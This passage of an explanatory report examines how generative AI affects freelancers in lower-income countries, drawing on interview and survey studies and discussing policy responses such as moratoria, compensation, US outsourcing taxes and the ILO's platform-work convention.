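| AI answers, 2024 | $0.30 |

At the 2024 price, a freelancer in Freetown could ask 100 questions every working day for about 66 cents a month. Much of the financial barrier for simple tasks therefore comes from selling AI as a monthly subscription, and pay-as-you-go access could remove that part. But an AI agent that builds and tests an online shop processes far more text than a chatbot answering a question, so the freelancer would need a much bigger budget to compete for that work.

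## What freelancers in lower-income countries report

Most of the freelancers who spoke to researchers in Bangladesh and Serbia use AI and find that it saves them time, but many also say it has taken small jobs and pushed down prices. Their accounts, and similar ones from Kenya, India and Indonesia, show how clients use AI to bargain and why people leave a platform. Data that only counts posts and contracts doesn't include this information. Almost none of the accounts come from people who have given up freelancing.

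### Four small samples

Hasan (2026) interviewed freelancers in Bangladesh for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, and Vukmirović (2026) surveyed freelancers in Serbia for *Serbian Freelancers on Upwork in the Age of AI*. Latif compared the disruption model's results with the views of freelancers in Nairobi. Natarajan and colleagues at the Aapti Institute, a research organisation, spoke to workers in India and Indonesia for UNDP.

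| | Place and date | Sample | Recruitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hasan | Bangladesh, May to August 2025 | 30 interviews | Personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups |
| Latif | Nairobi, January to July 2024 | 52 survey answers, 20 follow-up interviews | Selection for variety, then referrals |
| Natarajan and colleagues | India and Indonesia, published December 2025 | 6 or 12 workers, 12 experts | Workers from jobs that AI does well and jobs it does badly |
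| Vukmirović | Serbia, March to April 2026 | 62 survey answers, 6 interviews | Upwork and Serbian freelancer communities |

Natarajan and colleagues studied either six or twelve workers (their description is ambiguous), all aged between 20 and 30. They also compared job posts from before and after the release of generative AI tools, but found no statistically significant effect. Of Hasan's 30 freelancers, 25 were students, though 18 of the 30 helped to support their families. Serbia, the richest of the five countries, is in the upper-middle-income group in the World Bank's July 2025 classification, one step below high income.

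These samples are too small and too selective to show how common an experience is in any of the countries. They also include nobody from a rich country, so they can't show whether freelancers in lower-income countries lose more work than those in rich countries.

### The adoption bind

Of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, 21 used AI in their own work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Those who used AI were more likely to say this (13 of 21) than those who didn't mention using it (three of nine).

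Most of the 16 thought the losses would affect other people. Five said that AI would replace beginners or people who didn't update their skills, three said it would replace basic tasks such as banners and simple logos, and three said it would affect kinds of work other than their own. One web developer said that AI had been very bad for designers and writers but that web work was still in demand. Another web developer, who also worked at a software company, said that AI had already replaced all the junior positions.

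Hasan calls their situation the "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to avoid falling behind, but when competitors and clients use it too, the work looks easier and its price falls. One of the 30, a student who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, said that designers in his community used to have an unwritten rule never to sell a logo for less than $5, but that some now charged $1 to $3.

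In the following example, a designer can make 20 logos a month without AI and 40 with it, and can sell all of them:

| Monthly income | Nobody else uses AI, $5 a logo | Everyone else uses AI, $2 a logo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She doesn't use AI | $100 | $40 |
| She uses AI | $200 | $80 |

Using AI doubles her income whatever the others do, so she has good reason to use it. But if everyone uses it, she has to sell twice as many logos to earn $80, which is less than the $100 she would have earned if nobody had used it.

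The example shows how the bind could work, but the interviews don't show that it caused the price cuts. Nobody told Hasan that using AI had lowered their own prices. The former designer blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Hasan presents the bind as a proposition to test and lists other limits of the study. The freelancers were mostly young students from a few networks, and they described their clients' motives second-hand. A language model first sorted their answers into categories and Hasan corrected the results, but no second person checked them.

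### "I can do this with AI, too"

AI can lower what clients offer to pay even when they don't use it. A 30-year-old marketing freelancer told Hasan that when she asks clients why they have offered less than her price, they say AI could do the job.

Suppose a freelancer asks for $50 and the client offers $30, saying he could use AI instead. If AI could give him a good enough result, $30 may be the most he will pay, but if he is bluffing, she could hold out for $50. She can't tell which, and he has dozens of other applicants, so she accepts. A researcher counting contracts on the platform would see a new contract and no loss, although the possibility of using AI has cost her $20. Exposure scores wouldn't reflect the loss either if AI can't do the job well.

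In Serbia, 48% of respondents said AI had made it harder to maintain their prices, and 52% said clients now expected faster or cheaper work. Only three of the 30 Bangladeshis described price pressure, and four described changes in what clients expected. The gap doesn't necessarily mean Serbians face more pressure, because Hasan counted what people brought up in conversation, and a survey that asks about prices directly usually gets more people to mention them.

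Clients' expectations may also differ by the freelancer's country. Indonesian freelancers told Natarajan and colleagues that most clients expected faster work and sometimes encouraged them to use AI, but Indian freelancers reported no such expectations. The Indian freelancers often worked on retainer for clients who had found them by word of mouth, while the Indonesians relied more on Upwork and Fiverr and were paid by the project. Clients who know a freelancer well may put less pressure on her than clients choosing among many strangers. The sample was small, though, so the difference could also be due to chance.

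AI also changes what clients ask freelancers to do. A Bangladeshi designer said many clients now send her an AI-generated idea as the brief, which she has to redo. A developer said clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI, get stuck, and need a fairly senior person to finish it. Such a project might still appear as one job in a count of job posts, even though the freelancer gets only the last and hardest part.

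### What the Kenyan model predicts for writers

In Latif's model, a freelancer can face high disruption but have low vulnerability. For example, a writer might start using AI for every draft but keep all her clients.

The model starts with the tasks that make up an occupation, including unpaid ones. Latif had GPT-4 rate each task from 1 to 10 on five characteristics, such as how much it depends on context and how much data AI has to learn from, then checked and adjusted the ratings. A formula turns them into three scores between 0 and 1:

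- **Substitution:** AI does most of the task, but a person is still involved. This is narrower than the usual meaning of substitution.
- **Automation:** AI does the whole task, including the decisions.
- **Enhancement:** AI helps the person do the task better or faster.

Drafting articles, the core of a freelance writer's work, scores 0.45, 0.29 and 0.71. Disruption is 1 minus the product of (1 − score) for the three scores, or 1 − (0.55 × 0.71 × 0.29) = 0.89. A single high score makes disruption high, even if AI only helps the writer.

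Vulnerability counts automation one and a half times as heavily as substitution and subtracts enhancement. For drafting, that gives 0.45 + (1.5 × 0.29) − 0.71 = 0.175, which becomes 0.09 after Latif rescales the results to run from −1 to +1. Other parts of a writer's job have very different scores:

| Writing task | Paid share | Disruption | Vulnerability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | 100% | 0.89 | 0.09 |
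| Proofreading | 87% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Research | 87% | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| First discussions with a client | 50% | 0.39 | −0.27 |

The low vulnerability score for drafting is hard to believe, given how far demand for writing has fallen. It depends heavily on a rating of 4 out of 10 for the data available on drafting, compared with 9 for proofreading. In Latif's formula, a data rating of 4 adds only about 3% of the maximum to the substitution score, while a rating of 8 adds the full amount. Since AI systems were trained on enormous numbers of articles and blog posts, 8 seems more realistic. That rating would raise drafting's substitution and automation scores and lower its enhancement score, and so raise its vulnerability score.

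Unpaid tasks make writers look even safer. They account for 35% of a writer's work in the model and have an average vulnerability of −0.45, compared with 0.32 for paid tasks. The overall score is (0.65 × 0.32) − (0.35 × 0.45), or about 0.05. But Latif's formula counts substitution and automation only to the extent that a task is paid. Fully unpaid tasks can therefore never add to vulnerability, so the finding that they protect freelancers follows from how the formula is built.

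### What Kenyan freelancers worried about

In the Nairobi survey, writers were the most worried about losing work to AI, although the model scores them as the least vulnerable. Transcribers were the least worried:

| | Vulnerability, paid tasks only | Vulnerability, all tasks | Average worry (0 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 0.32 | 0.05 | 2.44 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.42 | 0.21 | 1.76 |
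| Transcription | 0.53 | 0.23 | 1.28 |
| Web and software development | 0.66 | 0.37 | 2.00 |

The averages come from only 41 people, or about ten per occupation, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the writers' worry fits the job posts from that period better than the model does. Developers may have been less worried in early 2024 because AI was still poor at building whole applications. Their high vulnerability score looks more plausible now that web development posts have fallen sharply in 2026.

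Of the 52 respondents, 41 thought they could probably or definitely move to other work if AI replaced part of their job, and two were sure they couldn't. Freelancers who felt in control of their work and satisfied with their finances were more confident of finding enough work over the next six months. Concern about AI, hours worked and years of experience had no clear effect on that confidence.

People who used AI more tended to worry less, but the relationship was weak and just short of statistical significance. In the Bangladeshi interviews, AI users were more likely to say that AI was replacing work, but most of them expected it to replace other people's work, so the two findings don't conflict.

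Some Kenyans also saw new work in AI. One web developer said the platform Freelancer was hiring many Kenyans to judge AI answers in languages such as Swahili. He described these jobs as low-paying and expected AI to eventually replace him in the high-paying ones.

### Time and money spent on bidding

Freelancers use AI for unpaid work as well as for paid jobs. In Serbia, 39% of respondents used it for proposals and communication. About a tenth of the Kenyan answers on where AI could save time dealt solely with finding and applying for jobs, and nearly half mentioned research, ideas or talking to clients.

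Latif argues that the wide use of AI that relieves freelancers of unpaid work also makes their paid work easier to replace. Faster applications can also create more work for clients. A Serbian data specialist who had hired people on Upwork told Vukmirović about a flood of meaningless applications that were probably AI-generated. Clients may overlook a carefully written proposal among so many.

Bidding also costs money. One Serbian developer said that only about $130 of a $200 job reached him after he paid for proposals, Upwork's fees and transfers. Upwork's current maximum fee of 15% would account for $30 of the $70 difference, leaving at least $40 for proposals and transfers. If competition forced him to pay for twice as many bids to win each job, his income would fall even if his rate and number of jobs stayed the same, and contract records wouldn't show the loss.

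### Why people leave

In Serbia, 89% of respondents said that conditions on Upwork had become worse over the past two years. Vukmirović lists five pressures behind the decline in active Serbian freelancers there:

- changes to fees and to how visible freelancers are on the site
- growing global competition
- too many freelancers for the available work
- AI's effect on demand
- Serbia's tax rules and other regulations

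AI is not clearly the largest problem respondents report. Fees and oversupply were each a major problem for 61% of them, while 53% said AI had reduced demand in their field. Among those who had cut back on Upwork, 31% gave AI-driven changes as a reason. The share who had personally lost a job to AI is uncertain because Vukmirović gives it as 24% in one place and 6% in another, which would be 15 or four people.

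AI could also add to some of the other pressures, for example by helping more people apply for the same jobs. A freelancer who blames oversupply may be describing an effect of AI without knowing it. But oversupply existed before ChatGPT, so AI can't be its only cause.

Freelancers who leave Upwork may still find freelance work elsewhere. Serbian freelancers also found work through LinkedIn (68%), referrals and networks (60%) and local contacts (44%), but only 8% used other freelance platforms. These alternatives are probably less useful to beginners, who have no past clients to recommend them.

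### When clients came back, for a while

One Kenyan developer told Latif that his workload had fallen at first, especially in writing, but that clients had then come back because AI's work wasn't good enough. In March 2024, he said AI was making everything easier. By the end of September, he was struggling to find web and software jobs and thinking of moving into video editing and marketing. Latif learned of this change only because the two were in touch again, so a study that interviewed people once would have recorded only his earlier optimism.

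Kenya's academic ghostwriters also faced competition from AI. They wrote essays for students abroad to submit as their own, and some were graduates who couldn't find professional jobs. Context's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* describes Langat, a maths graduate who turned to essay writing after failing to find work as a statistician or a teacher. Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper that ran the same story, quoted a student in Wisconsin who tried ChatGPT but went back to paying writers in Africa after his professor returned the essay.

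That preference doesn't seem to have lasted. By August 2023, DW's *How AI puts Kenya's academic ghost writers out of business* was reporting that students had found a cheaper way to cheat. The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022* summarises a New York Times investigation from Nairobi, where researchers estimated that at least 40,000 people did academic ghostwriting at its peak early in the decade. The trade has since shrunk to almost nothing. One writer's first assignment, a two-page essay, paid $7 for three hours' work.

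As with the $30 article in the earlier example, low pay didn't protect these jobs once AI could do them acceptably in a few minutes. But the collapse is a poor guide to freelance work in general, because essays are a standard kind of text, students can get them from a free chatbot, and many only need to pass. The figure of 40,000 is a rough estimate for an industry whose workers had good reason to hide what they did, and most of them wouldn't appear in the records of Upwork or Freelancer.com.

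### Learning to keep up

Freelancers who want to move into safer work usually have to train themselves. All the workers Natarajan and colleagues interviewed had taught themselves to use AI. In Bangladesh, ten of the 30 said AI was forcing them to change or update their skills.

For *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 freelancers about this kind of learning and interviewed 20 of them. They recruited through a job post on Upwork and accepted only people who had used generative AI to learn and had recently worked on their skills. They don't report where participants lived, so the results aren't specific to lower-income countries.

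About half of respondents spent two to five hours a week learning, and another quarter spent more than six. Interviewees mostly chose skills that clients were asking for, which Imteyaz and colleagues call a shift from learning for growth to learning for survival. One marketer felt overwhelmed because new advertising platforms kept appearing before she could master Google Ads. Trying a new skill on a paid job is also risky on a platform with public ratings. If a designer does the job badly, the review can make it harder for her to get work she already does well.

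AI made it easier to plan lessons and get quick explanations, but freelancers had to check its advice because it was inconsistent. They also found it hard to prove what they had learned, a problem the researchers call "invisible competencies". Someone who learns data analysis from ChatGPT has no certificate and no teacher to vouch for her, so some interviewees took formal courses mainly for the certificate. Certificates may not help for long if clients are giving credentials less weight, which Siddiq and Zhang's contract records suggest but don't prove.

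Other freelancers could help, but they are also competitors. One interviewee would explain the general process behind a project but not share the finished work, and he usually expected useful knowledge in return. This puts newcomers with nothing to trade at a disadvantage, as does having no reviews when they bid for work.

### From writing to correcting

AI may also take away the paid practice through which freelancers learn. In the survey by Imteyaz and colleagues, 25 of the 71 respondents mentioned relying too much on AI or losing skills. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that the problem goes beyond individual habits because clients increasingly produce a first draft with AI and pay a freelancer to correct it. A writer then spends her hours removing mistakes instead of practising writing. If AI becomes good enough to correct itself, she loses that work too and has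 fewer skills to fall back on.

Rajpal's example is translation, where agencies were paying people to correct machine-translated drafts well before ChatGPT. They pay less for this than for translation from scratch, although a fluent but wrong draft can take more care. Suppose a translator earns $50 for translating a text in five hours, or $10 an hour, and $25 for correcting a machine draft of the same text. If the draft is good and takes two hours, she earns $12.50 an hour, but if it is bad and takes four, she earns $6.25. Even with good drafts, her total income falls unless she finds more texts to correct.

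Serbian interviewees were more positive and described checking and improving AI's output as new, higher-value work. They may have been thinking of different jobs. Finishing a half-built application takes an experienced developer, who may be able to charge for that experience, while many more people can tidy up a blog post. None of these researchers measured what the same freelancer earned for creating work and for correcting AI's output. Rajpal makes an argument about deskilling but doesn't test it, and draws partly on interviews for an unfinished study.

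### Beginners, as others describe them

Freelancers in several of these studies agree that beginners and small tasks suffer first, and many say that prices have fallen. But few of these freelancers were beginners, which makes their agreement less convincing. Hasan included only people who had finished at least three paid projects and earned more than $300. Imteyaz and colleagues required a year's experience, and 87% of the Serbian respondents had a perfect Job Success Score, Upwork's rating of past work. Someone who had applied for six months without winning a job would rarely appear in these samples.

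Established freelancers also have a motive to believe that skill will protect them, because a designer who thinks AI replaces only people who don't keep up can feel safe by keeping up. A beginner who can't find work in the same market might instead blame a lack of reviews. In the survey by Imteyaz and colleagues, the most common complaint, from 33 of 71 respondents, was growing competition, including from beginners who could now do skilled work with AI. Beginners may threaten other freelancers' prices even while finding little work themselves.

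Recruiting freelancers through friends and online groups can also make their answers more alike. If 15 members of one Facebook group have read the same post about logos selling for $1, their answers are closer to one report than to 15. The claims about beginners and small tasks have independent support from job posts, which show a relative fall in demand for novices and large early losses among short jobs.

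Prices are harder to check, because contract records don't clearly show whether individual freelancers cut their rates. The interviews suggest that some did, but they also suggest causes other than AI. Nearly half of the Serbian respondents complained about competitors dumping prices, which could happen without AI. The surveys miss people who left because they couldn't live on the new prices, so the damage may be worse than respondents describe. Hasan proposes that platforms use their own records to track the price of the same type of task over time and the share of jobs that go to new accounts.

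## What the losses mean for the politics of AI development

Freelancers in lower-income countries have almost no say in how AI develops, and nobody compensates them when they lose work to it. They can't vote for the governments that regulate the largest AI companies, and those governments' retraining and welfare programmes don't cover them. Both problems would exist even if freelancers in rich countries lost just as much work.

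### Who gains when an article goes to AI

According to the Miami Herald, a UN scientific panel found that the United States has 75% of the capacity of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

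An American copywriter has little influence over OpenAI either, but she can vote for politicians who could regulate it, tax it or pay for her retraining. A copywriter in Lahore can't. The earlier example of the $30 article shows why this matters:

| | Writer in Lahore does it | AI does it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client in Ohio, total cost including her time | $70 | $21 | $49 better off |
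| AI company in California, revenue | $0 | $1 | $1 better off |
| Writer in Lahore, income | $30 | $0 | $30 worse off |

All $50 of the gains are in the United States. The writer loses $30, minus whatever he can earn in the hours he gets back. Americans as a group could pay him the full $30 and still be $20 better off. If he lived in Ohio, the tax and benefit system would make up a little of his loss, because he would pay less tax and might qualify for food assistance. But he lives in Lahore, and no such system transfers money to him from a client in Ohio.

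Governments could speak for their freelancers in decisions about AI, but they won't necessarily do so. Guterres wants countries exposed to AI to have a voice in those decisions, as EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Bangladesh has more than 650,000 online freelancers by UNDP's count, which is well under 1% of its population. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that Bangladesh abstained when the ILO voted in June 2026 on a treaty that covers them.

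### The threat to exports

Governments of poorer countries also have reasons to worry about AI beyond its effect on freelancers. *AI could keep poor countries poor*, an essay from the blog Under Development, argues that every country with sustained rapid growth since 1950 achieved it through exports. Selling abroad brings in foreign currency and can make firms better at what they do. In one experiment, Egyptian rug workshops randomly chosen to receive foreign orders increased their profits by 16% to 26% and eventually made better rugs with the same looms.

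The internet let countries export office work as well as goods. But work is easiest to send abroad when it is done entirely on computers and the results are easy to check, and the same kind of work is easiest for AI to automate. According to the essay, the first signs of trouble are in hiring. Call centres and back offices in the Philippines employ 1.9 million people and bring in more than 8% of GDP, but their job growth slowed from 135,000 in 2023 to 120,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025. India's top IT firms hired about 600,000 new graduates in the 2022 fiscal year but only about 120,000 in 2025, though part of that fall came from the end of a post-pandemic hiring boom.

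Total employment in both industries was still growing, so these figures don't show that AI has closed off the export route. They also cover employees rather than freelancers. But the two groups are connected, because a graduate in Bengaluru who can't get a job at an IT firm may start bidding for work on Upwork.

Gmyrek and colleagues add that clerical jobs once gave many people in today's rich countries, especially women, a way into better work. If AI takes over such jobs before poorer countries have created many of them, people there may never have that opportunity. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz made a broader version of this argument before ChatGPT, warning in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could reverse developing countries' gains from trade, because it saves labour and tends to let a few firms, mostly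 in rich countries, take most of the market. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, which includes the study by Natarajan and colleagues, also warns that AI may widen inequality between countries.

Under Development disputes the common claim that workers in poorer countries are cheap enough to compete with AI. It says the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 10 to 50 a year. If AI costs $100 for a task that a worker does for $5, a tenfold yearly fall makes it cheaper than the worker within two years. The worker would have to accept ever lower pay to keep up. This argument applies only to tasks that AI can already do well enough. The fee is also often a small part of the client's cost, and the time the client spends checking the result falls much more slowly than the cost of running AI.

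### Slowing or steering AI

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems), according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

A moratorium would do little for freelance writers, because early versions of ChatGPT were already good enough to take much of their work, and clients would keep the tools they have. Programmers would gain more. In the example of the online shop, the developer abroad would keep the job if AI stopped improving at a point where the client would still need 100 hours to build the shop with it.

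The best objection to slowing AI to protect freelancers is that far more people in poorer countries could benefit from AI than sell freelance work. *Under Development* gives the example of a clinic without a doctor that could get medical advice from a phone. If the clinic's patients have to wait years for a better system so that a programmer in the capital can keep his clients, slowing AI may harm the country overall. A moratorium may still make sense because of other dangers, but freelancers' losses alone are a weak argument for it.

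Korinek and Stiglitz support steering AI, which would mean favouring systems that help workers over systems that replace them. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (July 2026), two networks of campaign groups asked for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights, development and environmental limits.

Steering AI development is difficult because the same tool can both assist workers and replace them, as ChatGPT does with copywriters, so a government can't support one use and block the other by choosing between products. Ide and Talamàs's work, as summarised by IESE Insight, suggests a more practical distinction between autonomous AI and assistants, because the main threat to the least knowledgeable workers comes from AI that can work alone for hours or days. A government could, in principle, discourage autonomous systems and leave assistants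 alone. But AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build autonomous systems, since clients pay for finished work, and the governments best placed to restrain these companies are also those whose citizens gain most from cheap services.

### Sharing the gains across borders

Korinek and Stiglitz also propose reforming the rules of the world economy so that developing countries get more of AI's benefits. In the article's example, the gains are larger than the writer's loss, so there is clearly enough money for this. Deciding whom to tax and whom to pay is much harder.

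The AI company earns only $1 from the article, so a 50% tax on that would raise 50 cents towards the writer's $30. Nearly all of the gain goes to the client, and no government records the money and time she saves by not hiring someone. A tax on AI companies could still raise large sums from their other business, but the amount would be unrelated to what freelancers have lost.

The freelancers who lost work to AI would also be hard to identify. If a translator's orders fall from 20 a month to 16, the cause could be AI, new competitors or a change in the platform's ranking. Someone who subcontracts through another person's account has no record of lost orders. A beginner who would have found a first client without AI has no past earnings to show a loss. The people who could prove a loss would mostly be established freelancers, who may not be the ones who most need help.

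The cost of compensation is less of an obstacle. Freelancers in exposed work lost about $1,110 a year on average, based on the earnings Liu and colleagues recorded. Replacing that income for a million people would cost $1.1 billion a year, a little over a quarter of the money that passed through Upwork in 2025.

Paying governments to strengthen social insurance for everyone would be simpler, but freelancers might still miss out. In India, social protection is slowly reaching drivers and couriers who work through apps, but Natarajan and colleagues find that the government has barely considered online workers. The best objection to sharing the gains is political, because nobody has the authority to tax them worldwide and voters in rich countries have little reason to pay for losses abroad when some of them are also losing their jobs to AI.

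### Widening access

Wider access to AI has the most official support of the three demands, probably because rich countries would have to give up the least to meet it. In November 2026, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Participants proposed shared regional pools of specialised AI chips, and the summit called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity.

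Shared chips could help a university in Nairobi train a Swahili language model, but a freelancer there can already use ChatGPT. Her main problem is that clients and competitors can use it too. In the earlier example, AI doubled the logo designer's output but lowered the price of a logo so much that her earnings fell from $100 to $80. Giving AI to the designers who still lacked it would not raise that price and could lower it further.

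This objection is much weaker for the country as a whole. Farmers, teachers and small firms can benefit from AI without competing for the same foreign clients. Firms that grow may start hiring local freelancers, though those jobs would probably pay less than work for foreign clients.

US policy could also limit access. Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) reports that President Trump has threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, which could affect a $160 billion pipeline of data centre investment in India. The tax would have little direct effect on freelancers, because they can use AI hosted in another country. It would matter more if Ide and Talamàs are right that control over computing power helps determine whether a country exports complex or routine work.

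### What the polls say

People in lower-income countries are generally more positive about AI than people in rich ones, which makes it harder to argue for slowing AI on their behalf. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people in 47 countries and found that 57% of respondents in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

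National income doesn't fully explain attitudes, however. In *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) found that about half of adults in the United States were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share was about the same in Brazil, a middle-income country, but only 16% in South Korea, a rich one. Many people in poorer countries also know little about AI. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with about half of Americans.

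Neither poll can show what freelancers want, because a random survey of 1,000 adults in Bangladesh would include about half a dozen online freelancers. Most of the others would have jobs that AI can't do and good reason to see it as a source of cheap advice and education. Freelancers who use AI every day have mixed views. In the interviews and surveys described earlier, many found it useful but also thought it was taking work, though often from other people.

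People can also be hopeful about AI without wanting it to develop as fast as possible. Someone can expect better health care from AI and still want a say in who controls it. A better test would ask people to choose, for example, between better AI tools next year and keeping more online jobs for five years. Without such evidence, a campaigner who says that poorer countries want AI slowed is speaking for people who, on average, seem less worried about it than Americans are.

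### Which arguments need heavier losses in poorer countries?

It is still unclear whether freelancers in lower-income countries lose more work than those in rich countries who sell the same services. Most of the political arguments don't depend on their losing more. For example, if a writer in Ohio and a writer in Lahore each lose a fifth of their orders, only the writer in Ohio can vote for the politicians who regulate OpenAI.

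| Argument | Does it need heavier losses in poorer countries? |
| --- | --- |
| People whose work AI affects should have a say in it | No |
| Countries that gain from AI should compensate people abroad who lose | No |
| Poorer countries should come first when money is short | No, if the same loss does more harm there |
| AI threatens growth based on exporting services | No, but the losses must be large enough to affect the whole economy |
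| Wider access to AI would help poorer countries | No |
| AI should slow down for the sake of poorer countries | Heavier losses wouldn't be enough, because the harm would have to outweigh the benefits to everyone else there |
| Clients replace freelancers in poorer countries first | Yes |
| AI widens the gap between freelancers in rich and poor countries | Yes, in most cases |

The last answer is less definite because freelancers' income can change even when their amount of work doesn't. If US freelancers start charging more per job and those in Pakistan start charging less, the income gap between them widens even if both keep all their work.

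A campaigner for compensation therefore has little reason to rely on Betai and Chen's figures, which could turn out to be wrong. It would be safer to argue that the same loss does more harm to someone with no savings or unemployment insurance. That argument also gives a poor freelancer in Ohio a stronger claim than a successful one in Dhaka, so it supports helping people by need rather than by country.

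### Would a tax on outsourcing help anyone?

US politicians have mostly treated workers abroad as rivals. The *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), or HIRE Act, a bill by the Republican senator Bernie Moreno, would put a 25% tax on payments businesses make to foreigners for work that benefits US consumers, and stop businesses from deducting those payments from their taxable profits. The bill makes no exception for small jobs or self-employed people, so it would cover a developer abroad who builds an online shop. The shop's owner would probably pay the developer through a US company such as Upwork, but the Treasury could write rules to stop businesses from avoiding the tax through intermediaries.

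Suppose the shop owner's business pays the 21% US corporate tax rate. It would pay the developer $2,200 and the government $550, a total of $2,750. Because it couldn't deduct any of this, it would have to earn about $3,480 before tax to cover the cost. Adding $400 for her time finding and managing him gives the following comparison:

| | Today | With the HIRE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer abroad | $2,600 | $3,880 |
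| US developer | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| AI, if it takes 80 hours of her time | $3,220 | $3,220 |

Today, the developer abroad is the cheapest option. With the tax, AI is the cheapest and the US developer is still by far the most expensive. The tax moves the job from the freelancer abroad to AI because a subscription from a US company isn't an outsourcing payment. Without the tax, AI would be the cheapest only if it took less than about 65 hours of her time; the tax raises that limit to about 97 hours.

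US freelancers would gain some work. They could charge up to 58% more than a foreign competitor and still win the job, whereas today they have to charge about the same. This would help them most against freelancers who charge close to US rates, namely those in other rich countries and the most successful ones in poorer countries. It would not help a US writer who charges four times as much as her competitor in Lahore.

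The tax is meant to discourage outsourcing, and its revenue would go to retraining and apprenticeships in the United States, with none going to freelancers abroad. US clients sent those freelancers at least $1.8 billion through Upwork in 2025. If all of it counted as outsourcing and clients kept spending the same amount, the tax would raise about $460 million a year from these payments.

The bill has made little progress. In September 2025, Senate Democrats blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop (Senator Moreno's office, *Moreno Bill to Crackdown on Foreign Outsourcing Blocked by Senate Democrats*, 2025). It was still with the Senate Finance Committee in late summer 2026 (PolicySoup, *HIRE Act*), and PolicyRisk listed no cosponsors. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

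A milder House bill from February 2026, described in congress.wiki's *To amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986*, would remove the tax deduction without adding the 25% tax. At a 21% tax rate, a foreign freelancer who charges $100 would then cost a company as much after tax as an American who charges $127.

In October 2026, the Trump administration also suspended six outsourcing companies, including Infosys, Tata and Wipro, from a programme that employers use to sponsor foreign workers for permanent residence. Vice President JD Vance accused such companies of helping to undercut American wages, according to Prokerala's *Vance targets foreign IT outsourcing firms* (2026). These measures affect people who move to the United States, and some companies might respond by hiring the same people remotely. But the Indian think tank GTRI warned that restrictions on outsourcing could follow, according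 to Deccan Chronicle's *US Move Against IT Firms Signals Protectionist Shift, Risks India’s Exports* (2026).

### Allies or rivals?

Freelancers in rich and poor countries compete for the same jobs, so they have opposite interests in any rule about where clients can hire, but both benefit when there are more jobs. If AI takes 30 of 100 jobs, both groups are competing for the remaining 70, and a rule that moves ten of those from Lahore to Ohio doesn't bring back any of the 30.

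One US proposal treats AI and foreign workers as similar threats. The Keep Call Centers in America Act would require companies to tell customers when AI or someone abroad is handling their call, according to PolicyRisk's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. Companies would also have to give 120 days' notice before moving call centre work abroad, and the government would publish a list of those that do, according to Senator Gallego's office in *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). The disclosure rule could help or harm a call centre worker in Manila, depending on whether customers rejected AI or foreign workers.

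Workers in both countries could together support a rule that required disclosure only of AI use. They could also support lower platform fees, cheaper bidding and a way to appeal when a platform closes an account, since none of these depends on where a freelancer lives. The ILO's treaty covers some of these issues.

### A treaty that covers freelancers but not AI

The ILO's annual conference adopted its Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it and Indonesia voted in favour. It is the first binding international standard devoted to platform work, and it explicitly covers self-employed people who work online. ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would give a freelancer on Upwork the following:

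| Issue | What the treaty requires for self-employed freelancers |
| --- | --- |
| Pay | The money due to them, in full and on time, with clear information about deductions |
| Ranking and monitoring | Information about the automated systems a platform uses and how they affect access to work |
| Lost access to work | A written explanation, on request, of automated decisions that seriously harm them |
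| Closed accounts and withheld pay | A review of automated decisions, with human involvement |
| Minimum pay | Governments only have to consider it |
| Social security | At least the same terms as other self-employed people in the country |
| Work lost to clients' use of AI | No specific protection |

The treaty's rules on automated systems apply to the platforms' own algorithms. If Upwork's ranking system hides a translator's profile from clients, she could ask for an explanation. But if a client uses ChatGPT instead of posting the job, nobody has made a decision about her that she could challenge. Governments have a general duty to promote decent work and skills on platforms, but the treaty doesn't define how much they have to do.

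It is also uncertain how well the treaty would work across borders. Each country has to apply it to people who work there and to platforms that operate there, so a freelancer in Lahore would depend mainly on Pakistan ratifying it. If Pakistan did, and a US platform withheld $100 from the freelancer, Pakistani law should preferably apply, but the treaty allows exceptions and takes the contract into account. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, warns that platforms' contracts may send disputes to distant courts, where a case would cost far more than the sum at stake. He argues that such clauses should have no effect if they prevent workers from exercising their rights, because the treaty guarantees easy access to dispute resolution. De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations, and national courts may not agree with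 him.

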